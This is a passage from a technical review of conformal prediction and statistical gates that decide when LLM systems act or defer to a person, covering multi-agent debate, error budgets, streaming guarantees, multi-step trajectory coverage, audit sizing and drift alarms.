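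Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debated exam questions with ten possible answers for four rounds. In each round, every model stated a probability for each answer after reading a summary of the previous round. The system averaged the three sets of probabilities and calibrated a conformal threshold for each round on half of the questions in each of eight fields. It gave an answer if the prediction set contained only that one, and handed the question to a person if the set contained several answers or none.

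The guarantee is ordinary marginal coverage in any debate round chosen in advance. With a target of 95 percent, observed coverage on these questions and two other benchmarks ranged from 93.0 to 97.6 percent. Hu and Su had found that coverage collapses when models are calibrated alone and then shown unanimous wrong answers. Here the calibration scores came from the debates, so they already reflected the models' influence on each other.

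That influence was considerable. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer to 23.9 percent of these. Counting the questions they agreed on from the start, they were unanimously wrong on 586 and unanimously right on 3,434.

In the final round, the gate would have sent 81.9 percent of the 586 wrong agreements to a person, because their prediction sets contained more than one answer. It would also have sent 31.9 percent of the correct agreements.

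The gate caught 97.5 percent of the wrong agreements in law but only 11.4 percent in mathematics. The models were right on about 94 percent of the mathematics questions, so sets with a single answer already came close to the target of 95 percent coverage, and calibration needed to add few answers to reach it. A coverage target only catches errors in excess of the miscoverage level α. To catch more of the mathematics errors, Wang and colleagues would have had to set α well below the models' error rate in mathematics.

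In law, the models were wrong much more often, so the prediction sets had to include an average of 6.9 of the ten answers, which left the system hardly able to act.

### Does the conformal step add anything?

A simpler gate would accept the leading answer whenever its average probability is high enough. Wang and colleagues compared the conformal gate with rules of this kind on the same unanimous answers. One rule used an untuned cutoff of 0.95, and another used a cutoff tuned on the calibration questions. A third used a tuned cutoff on entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two columns and the numbers of wrong and right agreements.

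| Rule | Wrong agreements stopped | Right agreements also stopped | Wrong among the answers let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% | 4.3% |
| Leading probability of at least 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% | 4.6% |
| Tuned cutoff on leading probability | 79.7% | 33.5% | 5.0% |
| Tuned cutoff on entropy | 80.0% | 35.1% | 5.0% |

The conformal gate did slightly better than both tuned rules on both counts, but it stopped only about a dozen more wrong agreements. Some users would prefer the untuned cutoff of 0.95, which let through about 190 more answers than the conformal gate, about 15 of them wrong. Accepting every unanimous answer would have given an error rate of 14.6 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from having a cutoff rather than from how the conformal formula chose it.

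The rules are so similar because the thresholds are low. In seven of the eight fields, an answer entered the final set if its average probability reached a threshold that ranged from 0.3 to 2.7 percent, depending on the field. A set then has one answer only if the runner-up is below the threshold. This usually means that the leading answer has nearly all the probability, which is what the other rules check directly.

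The conformal gate adds a coverage guarantee and a list of candidate answers for the reviewer. The list is more useful in chemistry, where it averages 1.8 answers, than in law, where it averages 6.9. But the guarantee covers the prediction sets, not the answers the system gives. Someone who wants to limit the error rate among those answers could apply Learn then Test to the plain cutoff.

Wang and colleagues also tried ending the debate as soon as a round produced a set with one answer. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to this rule, because the system chooses the round after looking at the sets. Each round's set can miss the correct answer 5 percent of the time, so the probability of at least one miss over four rounds could be as high as 20 percent. A miscoverage level of 1.25 percent per round would lower that limit to 5 percent but would make the sets larger.

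In the experiment, this rule did better than its guarantee. Among questions settled before the last round, accuracy was between 90.0 and 96.8 percent depending on the field, compared with 67.9 to 94.9 percent when the system stopped at the first unanimous answer. But these accuracy figures cover different sets of questions. In law, where the gap was largest, the conformal rule settled only about 30 of 551 questions before the last round. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to this selection and do not claim that the models reasoned better.

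### Reliability among similar questions

Several of the same researchers built another gate in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The same three models debate for up to four rounds, but this gate estimates how reliable the answer is on questions like the current one, rather than using prediction sets.

It summarises each debate by two numbers, the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. For a new question, it looks up the k calibration questions whose debates had the most similar numbers, and computes

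lower bound = share right among the k − allowance for dissimilarity − √( ln(400) / (2k) ).

The second term allows for neighbours that are similar to the new question but not identical. The third allows for chance, and its 400 is four rounds times three choices of k, divided by a 3 percent risk that at least one bound is too high. The gate tries k = 128, 256 and 512 and uses the highest of the three bounds. The system answers if that bound reaches a preset level. If this doesn't happen within four rounds, a person takes over.

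The user sets a budget β for wrong actions, and the guarantee is

P( the system acts and is wrong ) ≤ β.

This is a share of all questions, including those the system passes on. Unlike the conformal guarantees, it also depends on two assumptions that the data can't confirm: that the allowance for dissimilarity is large enough, and that the two numbers capture nearly everything in the debate that bears on whether the answer is right. Wang and colleagues provide checks that can reveal a serious violation, and they set aside 2 percentage points of the budget for what the two numbers leave out.

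The table gives the results on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Wrong if it always answered | Budget for wrong actions | Acted on | Right among actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (professional exams) | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% |
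| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% |

Accuracy is good on the four benchmarks where Wang and colleagues consider the method usable, which exclude GPQA and MuSR. But every error budget is larger than the error rate of a system that answers every question. On ARC-Challenge, for example, a system with no gate would have been wrong 5 percent of the time, within the budget of 22 percent. The guarantee at these budgets therefore rules out very little, and the good results come from a gate that is much stricter than its guarantee requires.

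Wang and colleagues emphasise that the system used only 9 to 12 percent of its budget on those four benchmarks. This is mostly because of how they chose the budget. They tried a range of budgets on training data and picked the one that let the system act most often while wrong actions used at most 10 percent of that budget.

The budgets had to be large because the allowance for chance is large. With 512 neighbours, the allowance is 7.6 percentage points, so the lower bound could not exceed 92.4 percent even if all 512 answers were right. The method also reserves 5 points for statistical failure and lost information, so the system could never act with a budget below about 12.7 percent. On GPQA, the calibration data contained only about 218 questions, which limited the largest usable neighbourhood to 128 and raised the allowance to 15 points.

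A smaller budget can still work on an easy benchmark. With a budget of 15 percent, the system acted on 75 percent of BBH questions, and 99 percent of its answers were right.

Wang and colleagues also found little difference between their method and a plain cutoff. When they tuned a cutoff on the leading probability so that it acted about as often as their method, accuracy among the actions differed by at most 0.4 points on the four benchmarks. A learned classifier tuned in the same way differed from their method by at most 1.6 points. That largest difference was on LogiQA, where the classifier was better. They argue that their method has the advantage of turning a declared budget into a rule before deployment, but this would matter more if the budget were one a user might actually choose.

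### A limit that holds throughout a stream

The gates described so far use models that stay fixed after calibration. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a language model that a hospital or law firm runs on its own computers and keeps training on its own cases. Every update changes the model, so old and new answers are not exchangeable. The operator's contract might also limit the share of wrong answers at all times, which rules out methods that control the error rate only on average over the long run, such as adaptive conformal inference.

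Here, the system acts by releasing an answer to the user. It generates five or more answers to each question, takes the most common one, and measures its confidence by the share of answers that agree. An automatic check, which Khosravi and Huo call the verifier, later marks the answer as right or wrong. In their example, a hospital might check dosages against a set of rules.

The gate has to find a confidence cutoff above which the error rate is below the limit α. It tests each of 15 possible cutoffs with a separate series of imaginary bets.

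1. Each cutoff starts with an account of 1 unit. The account bets that the error rate among the answers this cutoff would release is below α.
2. Every time the cutoff would have released an answer, the account grows if the answer was right and shrinks if it was wrong. With α = 0.30 and a stake of 0.5, a right answer multiplies it by 1.15 and a wrong one by 0.65.
3. If the true error rate is 30 percent or more, the bet is fair at best, since 0.70 × 1.15 + 0.30 × 0.65 = 1. The probability that such an account ever reaches 150 is then at most 1/150.
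4. The gate certifies a cutoff when its account reaches 150, and uses the most permissive certified cutoff. With 15 cutoffs, the probability of ever certifying an unsafe one is at most 15/150, or 10 percent.

The third step uses Ville's inequality, which holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check the accounts after every answer without weakening the result. The inequality also allows the model to change between answers, as long as each stake and confidence score is fixed before the verdict comes in.

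The gate starts to act sooner when the error rate is further below the limit. At a limit of 30 percent, a cutoff with 10 percent errors needs about 60 answers with the stake above, while one with 27 percent errors needs about 2,300 even with the best possible stake.

The resulting guarantee is that, with high probability, the share of wrong answers among those released so far never exceeds α plus a margin. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers released. Its size in practice can't be calculated from the theorem, which contains constants without numerical values.

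The theorem also assumes that loosening the cutoff never lowers the model's error rate, and that a cutoff that was once safe stays safe unless the operator restarts the procedure or allows for some drift. The second assumption can fail when the model gets worse. In a live test with mathematics problems, the loosest safe cutoff became stricter three times in eight rounds of training.

Khosravi and Huo ran five live tests in which the model kept training on its own correct answers. They then replayed each stream in 20 different orders. No replay broke the limit by their criteria.

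| Test | Limit on wrong answers | Released | Wrong among released | Wrong if it released everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 15% | 64.7% | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 25% | 52.0% | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| HEAD-QA (health-care exams) | 30% | 90.9% | 27.2% | 28.5% |
| CaseHOLD (US case law) | 35% | 59.7% | 28.5% | 38.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 40% | 53.3% | 32.2% | 51.2% |

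On HEAD-QA, the conformal gate lowered the error rate by only 1.3 points. It released 90.9 percent of answers with no violations of the 30 percent error limit in 20 runs, but the model already met that limit without the gate, since it was wrong on 28.5 percent of all questions. A fixed cutoff released 82.3 percent with 24.0 percent wrong, also without a violation. With a limit of 20 or 25 percent, the gate released nothing.

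The other tests are better evidence that the gate is useful. On ARC-Challenge, the gate roughly halved the error rate, while the fixed cutoff exceeded the limit in all 20 runs.

The finding of "no violations" also depends on how Khosravi and Huo counted them. They started counting only after 500 released answers, even though they argue for a limit at every moment because an early cluster of errors can already break a contract. On MATH, they counted a violation only if the error rate exceeded the limit plus the theorem's margin. The highest error rate in any MATH run after the first 500 answers was 57.7 percent, which didn't count as a violation although the limit was 40 percent.

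The example hospital has a limit of 5 percent. In a separate test on eight benchmarks without live training, the gate released answers at that limit on only one, a set of school mathematics problems that the model got wrong 5 percent of the time without the gate.

The method needs a verdict on every answer, including the ones it withholds. This avoids the problem of learning only from reviewed cases, but an operator who can run the check before releasing an answer could simply block every answer that fails. The gate is most useful when the verdict arrives later or is impractical to get for every answer. For the second case, Khosravi and Huo offer a version that checks a random sample. When it checked one answer in ten, the gate took about ten times as long to certify its first cutoff, and 6 of 20 runs had a violation, compared with 1 of 20 when it checked every answer. The margin in the theorem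 may account for some of these violations.

### What the average means for a hard question

For the MATH test, Khosravi and Huo also broke the results down by question difficulty, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (olympiad problems). The limit on wrong answers was 40 percent.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 89% | 70% | 61% | 47% | 26% |
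| Answers released | 88% | 83% | 65% | 31% | 6% |
| Right among released | 89% | 73% | 69% | 60% | 51% |

The gate withheld nearly all answers to the hardest questions. Those it released were right almost twice as often as the model's answers to those questions overall, but 49 percent were still wrong, which is above the limit.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the limit applies to all released answers together. Most were for easier questions, which brought the average down to 32.2 percent. The level 5 figure is also uncertain because it rests on few answers. Even if half of the test's 800 original questions had been at level 5, the gate would have released only about 24 answers there.

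For a student who asks a level 5 question and gets an answer, the error rate is closer to 49 percent than to the average of 32 percent. The answer is about as likely to be wrong as right, even though the system met its limit and followed its rule correctly. The system's decision to answer is still informative, since it raises the probability that the answer is right from about 26 to 51 percent, but this is lower than the average suggests.

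This is probably because agreement between sampled answers is weaker evidence of correctness on hard questions, where a model can make the same mistake several times. An operator who knows the difficulty level in advance could run separate bets for each level. The gate would then have to be stricter at level 5 than it was here, and it might never certify a cutoff because so few answers at that level look safe.

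### Tasks with many steps

A system that works through a long task can go wrong at any step. Suppose the retailer's assistant handles a complaint in ten steps, such as finding the order, reading the policy and choosing a remedy, and each step has its own prediction set with 95 percent coverage.

In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) defines the trajectory coverage of a task with K steps as the probability that every set contains the right answer:

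trajectory coverage = P( Y₁ ∈ C₁ and Y₂ ∈ C₂ and … and Y_K ∈ C_K ).

The trajectory miscoverage rate is the probability that at least one set misses. It is at most the sum of the miss rates at the individual steps, however the errors at different steps are related. With ten steps at 5 percent each, the sum is 50 percent, so trajectory coverage, the probability that no set misses, is at least 50 percent.

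If errors are independent across the ten steps, trajectory coverage is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. It is at least that high if each step misses at most 5 percent of the time among tasks where all earlier sets were right. In the best case, trajectory coverage is 95 percent because all the misses fall on the same tasks, for instance when a few complaints are confusing from beginning to end. If we know only that each step has 95 percent coverage, trajectory coverage could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent.

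The retailer can guarantee 95 percent for the whole task, without knowing how the errors are related, by dividing the 5 percent by ten and calibrating each step at α = 0.005. Each step then needs at least 199 calibration cases for a finite threshold, and the sets will be larger, so the assistant will hand over more often. KnowNo instead scores each whole task by its worst step, which requires only 19 calibration tasks for a finite threshold at α = 0.05. But someone has to label every step of those tasks, and the retailer has to calibrate all the steps together, which may be impossible if they come from different suppliers.

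The retailer can't observe trajectory coverage while the assistant is working, because that would require knowing the right answer at every step. It can observe how often the assistant asks for help, which Li calls the trajectory escalation rate. Under the singleton rule, this is the share of tasks in which at least one set does not contain exactly one answer. These invented counts for 1,000 complaints illustrate the difference between the two rates.

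| | Every set has one answer | At least one step goes to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Every set contains the right answer | 300 | 300 |
| At least one set misses | 150 | 250 |

Trajectory coverage is 60 percent and the escalation rate is 55 percent. Of the 550 complaints that reached a reviewer, 300 had no miss. The assistant finished the other 450 by itself, and 150 of those contained a wrong decision that nobody saw.

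If the assistant becomes overconfident, more prediction sets shrink to a single wrong answer. The escalation rate and trajectory coverage then both fall, so a manager who watches only the reviewers' workload would mistake this for an improvement.

An early mistake can also affect every later step. If the assistant picks the wrong customer's order in the first step, it works on that order for the remaining nine, and calibration data from correctly handled complaints include no such cases. Trajectory coverage counts the complaint as one failure whether the assistant stops at the second step or sends nine more wrong instructions.

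## How should coverage be checked in a gate that is in use?

No reviewer sees the complaints that the assistant handles by itself, so its mistakes on them stay hidden unless the retailer looks for them. Before launch, the retailer can measure the gate's error rate on an audit set, a set of labelled cases not used for training or calibration. After launch, it can label a sample of live cases and test whether the error rate has risen.

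### Freeze the gate first

Before anyone looks at the audit data, the retailer should write down the model version, the prompt, the nonconformity score, α, the threshold and the action rule. It should also define what counts as a wrong action and list the rates it will report. Changing any of these later creates a new gate, which needs a new audit.

The coverage guarantee doesn't hold if an analyst chooses α after seeing the results, because the rank argument assumes that the position k of the threshold is fixed. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, describe an analyst who starts with 95 percent sets for a problem with two classes, finds that most sets contain both, and would like to switch to 80 percent. Someone who picks the α with conveniently small sets tends to pick positions where the calibration scores happen to be low, so the new score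 is more likely to exceed the threshold than the chosen α suggests.

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla restore the guarantee with a margin that covers every α at once. In the simplest version, the share of calibration scores at or below the threshold must be at least

1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The stated coverage then holds for all values of α simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the analyst may choose α after seeing the sets. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.10, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. With the retailer's 99 cases, it is 12.3 points, so no finite threshold could support a claim of 90 percent coverage. They also mention reserving a third set of cases for choosing α, which avoids the margin but leaves fewer cases for training and calibration.

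Choosing between scores or models after seeing their sets causes the same problem, and it can be much worse if the choice changes from case to case. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example with ten methods. For each request, one method, picked at random, returns an empty set and the other nine return every answer, so each method has 90 percent coverage. A retailer that always used the smallest set would have zero coverage, because it would get the empty set every time.

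Dividing α by ten would solve this, as with the ten-step complaints, but the sets would be large at α = 0.01 for each method. Hegazy and colleagues instead choose partly at random, which limits how strongly the choice can depend on the data. For example, if no method's chance of selection can more than double, α only has to be halved to 0.05 for each method. If all methods start with equal chances, the procedure still never picks from the larger half of the sets.

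### Count sets against right answers

Zwart's audit procedure, Calibrate-and-Audit, runs the frozen gate on the audit set and counts the cases by type of prediction set and by right answer. He works with two possible answers, but the same table works for the refund assistant's three. At the assistant's threshold of 0.60, no set can contain all three answers, which leaves seven types of set. The table below uses invented counts for an audit of 1,000 requests.

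| Prediction set | Should approve | Should decline | Should ask for documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 480 | 24 | 16 | 520 |
| decline | 4 | 60 | 6 | 70 |
| ask for documents | 8 | 4 | 108 | 120 |
| approve, decline | 45 | 30 | 4 | 79 |
| approve, ask | 50 | 4 | 80 | 134 |
| decline, ask | 2 | 22 | 30 | 54 |
| empty | 11 | 6 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 600 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |

Each rate the retailer needs is a sum of cells divided by another sum.

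| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | sets with the right answer / all requests | 905/1,000 = 90.5% |
| Acting | single-answer sets / all requests | 710/1,000 = 71.0% |
| Deferring | other sets / all requests | 290/1,000 = 29.0% |
| Wrong actions among all requests | wrong single answers / all requests | 62/1,000 = 6.2% |
| Wrong actions among actions | wrong single answers / single-answer sets | 62/710 = 8.7% |
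| Refunds paid among requests to decline | 24 / 150 | 16.0% |

The error rate also differs between actions. Approvals are wrong 7.7 percent of the time and refusals 14.3 percent, though the second figure is based on only 70 refusals.

The retailer can use the same counts to compare other rules for when the assistant should act. If the assistant also asked for documents whenever the set contained "decline" and "ask for documents", it would act on 76.4 percent of requests, and its error rate among actions would rise to 86/764, or 11.3 percent. In most of the new errors, a customer would have to send documents before the retailer declined the request, which costs far less than paying the customer by mistake.

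### How many audited cases are enough?

An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. With n audited actions and a true error rate p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.05 this falls below 5 percent once n reaches 59, so 59 audited actions without an error show, at 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 5 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299 audited actions without an error.

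If the audit finds errors, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact upper bound on the error rate. The bound is the error rate at which the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer would be 5 percent. The table lists the number of audited actions needed to bring the bound below a given limit.

| Wrong actions found | Error rate below 5% | Error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
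| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

For the refund assistant, 62 wrong actions out of 710 give an upper bound of 10.7 percent on the rate of wrong actions. The bound on the share of undeserving requests it pays is much looser, at 21.8 percent, because only 150 of the audited requests deserved a refusal.

The number of requests to audit grows quickly when harmful cases are rare. To show that a gate lets through less than 5 percent of fraud, the retailer needs 59 fraudulent requests in the audit, none of which the assistant approved. The table gives the number of randomly chosen requests that would, on average, contain enough fraudulent ones.

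| Share of requests that are fraudulent | To show that less than 5% gets through | To show that less than 1% gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 738 | 3,738 |
| 1% | 5,900 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 59,000 | 299,000 |

The lung-cancer audit had about 14 deaths in each evaluation set. A rule that released none of those 14 patients could still have a true release rate of 19 percent among patients who die.

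These bounds require independent audit cases from the same source as the cases in use. Zwart also stresses that they hold for a rate declared in advance at one fixed gate. Suppose the retailer tries 20 settings, each with a true error rate of 5 percent. If their errors were independent, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one setting had no errors in 59 actions, and the retailer would probably deploy that one. It can use the audit table to look for promising settings, but it needs new audit cases to certify the setting it picks.

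Reporting several rates for one gate also lowers the confidence that all their bounds hold at once. For five bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each needs 99 percent, and the smallest error-free audit that can support a 5 percent limit grows from 59 actions to 90.

### Look below the average

The simplest check for uneven coverage is to compute coverage separately for groups such as foreign and domestic customers. This only finds differences between the groups chosen for the check. When groups are small, chance alone can also make their coverage look different. If 20 groups of 50 cases each have a true coverage of exactly 90 percent, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one group's measured coverage will be 82 percent or less. The average distance between group coverage and the target, a common summary, would be around 3.4 points even though the true gap is zero.

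The retailer can also group cases by set size. In the audit table, coverage is 91.3 percent for single-answer sets and 96.3 percent for sets with two answers. This check is essential for a singleton gate, because coverage among single-answer sets is 1 minus the error rate among actions. But it can't detect differences in coverage between cases whose sets are the same size. The earlier parcel forecasts all had intervals of the same width, so grouping by width would put every parcel in one group and hide the gap between domestic and foreign parcels.

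Another method searches for the slice of the data with the worst coverage, such as all parcels for which a linear combination of weight and distance lies between two values. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues point out that with too little data, the search isolates the misses and makes coverage look worse than it is. The method also works poorly with categories such as destination country.

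They propose a learned check instead, called the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). If coverage is 90 percent at every input, the input does not help predict whether the set contains the truth. The check therefore tests whether a trained model can use the input to predict this.

1. Mark each audit case as 1 if its set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a classifier on part of the audit set to predict this mark from the input.
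3. On the rest, compare the classifier's prediction error with the error from always predicting 0.90. Rotate the parts so that every case serves for testing once.

If the classifier does better than the constant, coverage isn't 90 percent everywhere. With squared error, the best possible improvement is the average squared gap between actual and target coverage:

ERT = E[ (1 − α − p(X))² ],

where p(X) is the coverage at input X. In the parcel example, coverage was almost 100 percent for domestic parcels and 80 percent for foreign ones. Always predicting 0.90 has an average squared error of 0.09. A classifier that predicts 1.00 for domestic parcels and 0.80 for foreign ones reduces it to 0.08, so the ERT is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 points. With 1,000 test parcels, chance would move that estimate by about 0.002, so the gap would be clear. With 100 it would move by about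 0.006, and the retailer could miss it.

Apart from this sampling error, the ERT of any particular classifier is a lower bound. A classifier that isn't given the destination might detect no unevenness, but the retailer couldn't conclude from this that coverage is even. The ERT can also be positive when coverage is even but too low everywhere, so the retailer has to read it alongside the overall coverage.

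In Conformal Prediction Assessment, Zhou and colleagues use the same marks to train a classifier that estimates the coverage at each input. They adjust its probabilities to match observed frequencies, then average the distance between those probabilities and the target. The resulting index has one part for coverage below the target and one for coverage above it. In the parcel example, foreign parcels would contribute 0.05 to the first part and domestic parcels would contribute 0.05 to the second.

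The retailer can use the estimates to choose which cases to examine, but random errors in them raise the index, so the index can indicate a gap where none exists. Zhou and colleagues also recommend averaging over five random splits of the data, with a newly trained predictor in each, which evaluates a way of building gates. To evaluate one particular gate, the retailer should keep it fixed and train only the classifier.

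Neither learned method can detect a problem that is unrelated to the recorded inputs, or one in a group with only a few audit cases. Both also measure coverage over all requests, so to look for uneven errors among actions, the retailer could train the classifier on only the 710 requests on which the assistant acted and compare it with a constant error rate.

### Missing outcomes

As with the adaptive updates of α, the retailer doesn't know the right answers for the requests on which the assistant acts unless it labels a random sample of them. Complaints are a poor substitute because a fraudster who received a refund won't complain.

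Suppose that in one month the assistant acts on 7,100 of 10,000 requests, and the retailer sends a random 5 percent of those actions, or 355, to a reviewer. If the reviewer finds 31 wrong, the estimated error rate among actions is 8.7 percent, with an upper bound of 11.6 percent. Each sampled action represents 20, so the estimate for the whole month is 620 wrong actions.

A sample of the deferred requests also needs independent labels, because the reviewer who handled a request may have seen the assistant's shortlist and been swayed by it. Reviewers who label the sample shouldn't know the prediction set or whether the assistant acted.

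Coverage is harder to measure when the outcome depends on the action. Suppose the retailer can send each parcel with courier A or courier B and forecasts each courier's delivery time. It learns the actual time only for the courier it used. In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of coverage in this situation.

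- **Observed coverage** is the share of all parcels whose delivery time fell within the interval for the courier that carried them. (Qiao and colleagues call this marginal coverage.)
- **Action-conditional coverage** is the same share among only the parcels that went with courier B, for example.
- **Counterfactual coverage** for courier B is the share of all parcels whose delivery time would have fallen within B's interval if B had carried every one of them.

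The retailer can compute observed and action-conditional coverage from its records. But it needs counterfactual coverage to choose a courier, because it compares both forecasts for every parcel.

Coverage on the parcels B carries can differ widely from what it would be if B carried every parcel. Suppose half the parcels go to cities and half to the countryside, and B's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 day in cities and 3 days in the countryside. The retailer sends 90 percent of city parcels with B, but only 10 percent of country parcels, so 90 percent of B's recorded deliveries are in cities. Calibrating on all of B's recorded deliveries gives an interval of plus or minus 1.93 days. That interval covers 90 percent of the parcels B carries, but it would cover only 71 percent if B carried every parcel.

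More records wouldn't close this gap, because they would contain the same mix of parcels. Qiao and colleagues prove that a method which calibrates each action on its own recorded outcomes can keep such a gap however long it runs. They tested adaptive conformal inference, whose long-run guarantee applies only to the outcomes it observes. In one example, the rarest action had a 0.1 percent chance of selection, and prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 90 percent covered only about 42 percent of that action's counterfactual outcomes.

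Their correction counts each recorded miss in proportion to how unlikely the action was:

Z(a) = 1{action a taken} / (probability of taking a) × 1{outcome outside the set}.

On average, Z(a) equals the counterfactual miss rate. A recorded miss by courier B counts about 1.1 times (1/0.9) in a city and 10 times (1/0.1) in the countryside. In 1,000 parcels, B would have about 24 recorded misses in cities and 26 in the countryside. Their weighted total is 287, which recovers the miss rate of 29 percent. Qiao and colleagues use Z(a) in place of the ordinary miss in the adaptive update, with a separate αₜ for each action.

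Weighting works only if every action has some chance of selection for every case, the system records that chance, and no unrecorded fact influenced the choice. If a manager had kept the most difficult parcels away from B without recording it, the weights would be wrong. Rare actions also require many cases to study. If an action has a 1 percent chance of selection, 100,000 parcels provide about as much information about it as 1,000 direct observations. In the experiments, weighting greatly reduced the gaps in simulations with biased selection, but the gains varied on the other benchmarks.

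The retailer can give a few country parcels to courier B at random without much harm, but a hospital can't send high-risk patients home at random to learn what would happen to them. It can instead have experts label a random sample of such cases, though this gives the experts' judgement of the right action rather than an observed outcome.

### Labels can be wrong

Coverage measures agreement with the reference labels, which may contain mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of the assistant's actions are wrong, and reviewers independently mislabel 3 percent of requests. The audit would show an error rate of almost 5 percent, most of it due to the reviewers. No audit with such labels could certify an error rate below 1 percent. If the assistant instead learned from the same reviewers and shares their mistakes, the audit would understate the error rate, because it would count those shared mistakes as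 correct actions.

A guarantee may also fail when the labels change. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *Contract-Explicit Evaluation*, studied systems that extract relations between entities, such as people and places, from documents. The field has an original set of reference labels and later corrected versions, and the ranking of two systems can flip depending on which version is used. Lu and colleagues built a conformal layer to decide when a ranking is safe to report, calibrated it on one version of the labels and checked it on another. The guarantee failed, particularly for the pairs of systems whose order was in dispute. A revised layer passed only after they loosened the error limit from 10 to 20 percent.

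A team might save money by having language models label its audit cases. Lu and colleagues examined 17 models that judged 49,938 comparisons between answers. The researchers checked the verdicts against human labels where the judges disagreed, and attributed 65 percent of these cases to the judges' errors rather than real ambiguity. Disagreement between judges can therefore help the team choose which labels a person should check, though judges that agree can still be wrong.

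The retailer can estimate the quality of its labels by having two reviewers label some requests separately and a third settle any differences. The sample should include requests on which the original reviewer and the assistant agreed, since checking only disagreements would correct label errors that make the assistant look less accurate but miss those that make it look more accurate.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

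An audit describes the gate at one point in time. Repeating a standard test every week can detect later changes, but even if nothing changes, a test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm one time in twenty. If the retailer tests each week's new cases separately, that gives it a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Testing all the data so far doesn't solve the problem. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated streams of up to 1,000 observations with a constant average and recomputed a standard 90 percent lower bound on that average as the data came in. At any sample size fixed in advance, the bound was wrong about 10 percent of the time, as intended, but the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10 percent. The retailer could make each test stricter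 to compensate, but it would then detect real problems later.

### Alarms for a harmful rise in errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound that stays valid however often someone looks at it. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a loss, such as a wrong action or a set that misses the truth, and a tolerance for how much it may rise.
2. Compute an upper bound for the average loss from labelled cases before deployment.
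3. After each newly labelled case, update a lower bound for the average loss in deployment. This bound must hold at all times together.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the earlier upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the loss hasn't risen by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. For the refund assistant, the audit gave an upper bound of 10.7 percent on the share of actions that are wrong. With a tolerance of 3 points, the alarm goes off when the retailer can be confident that this share is above 13.7 percent. The labels may arrive late, and only the random sample of reviewed actions needs them.

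The tolerance lets the procedure ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on prediction sets for small photographs with artificial fog, and counted a 5-point loss of coverage as harmful. Only the densest of three levels of fog consistently raised an alarm. Fog reduced coverage less when they started with a lower miscoverage level, because the sets were larger.

When conditions keep changing, the procedure tracks the average loss since deployment began, so a long good record can hide a new problem. Suppose the sets miss 10 percent of the time for 10,000 cases, and then the miss rate jumps to 30 percent. The average takes another 3,333 cases to pass 15 percent, and the alarm comes even later. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that avoids this by starting a new test at every case. It will eventually raise a false alarm, but on average this takes at least 1/δ cases.

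### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale checks whether new cases still look like the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it in their textbook, and *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a version based on bets.

Each new case first gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of scores at least as high as its own. If 4 of 99 calibration scores are higher than the new one, the p-value is a random number between 0.04 and 0.05, and the randomness breaks ties. The new score is then added to the calibration scores. If all cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

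An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the p-values will be low, which happens if the right answers begin to fit worse. Each p-value p multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p.

| New case | p-value | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 3.44 |

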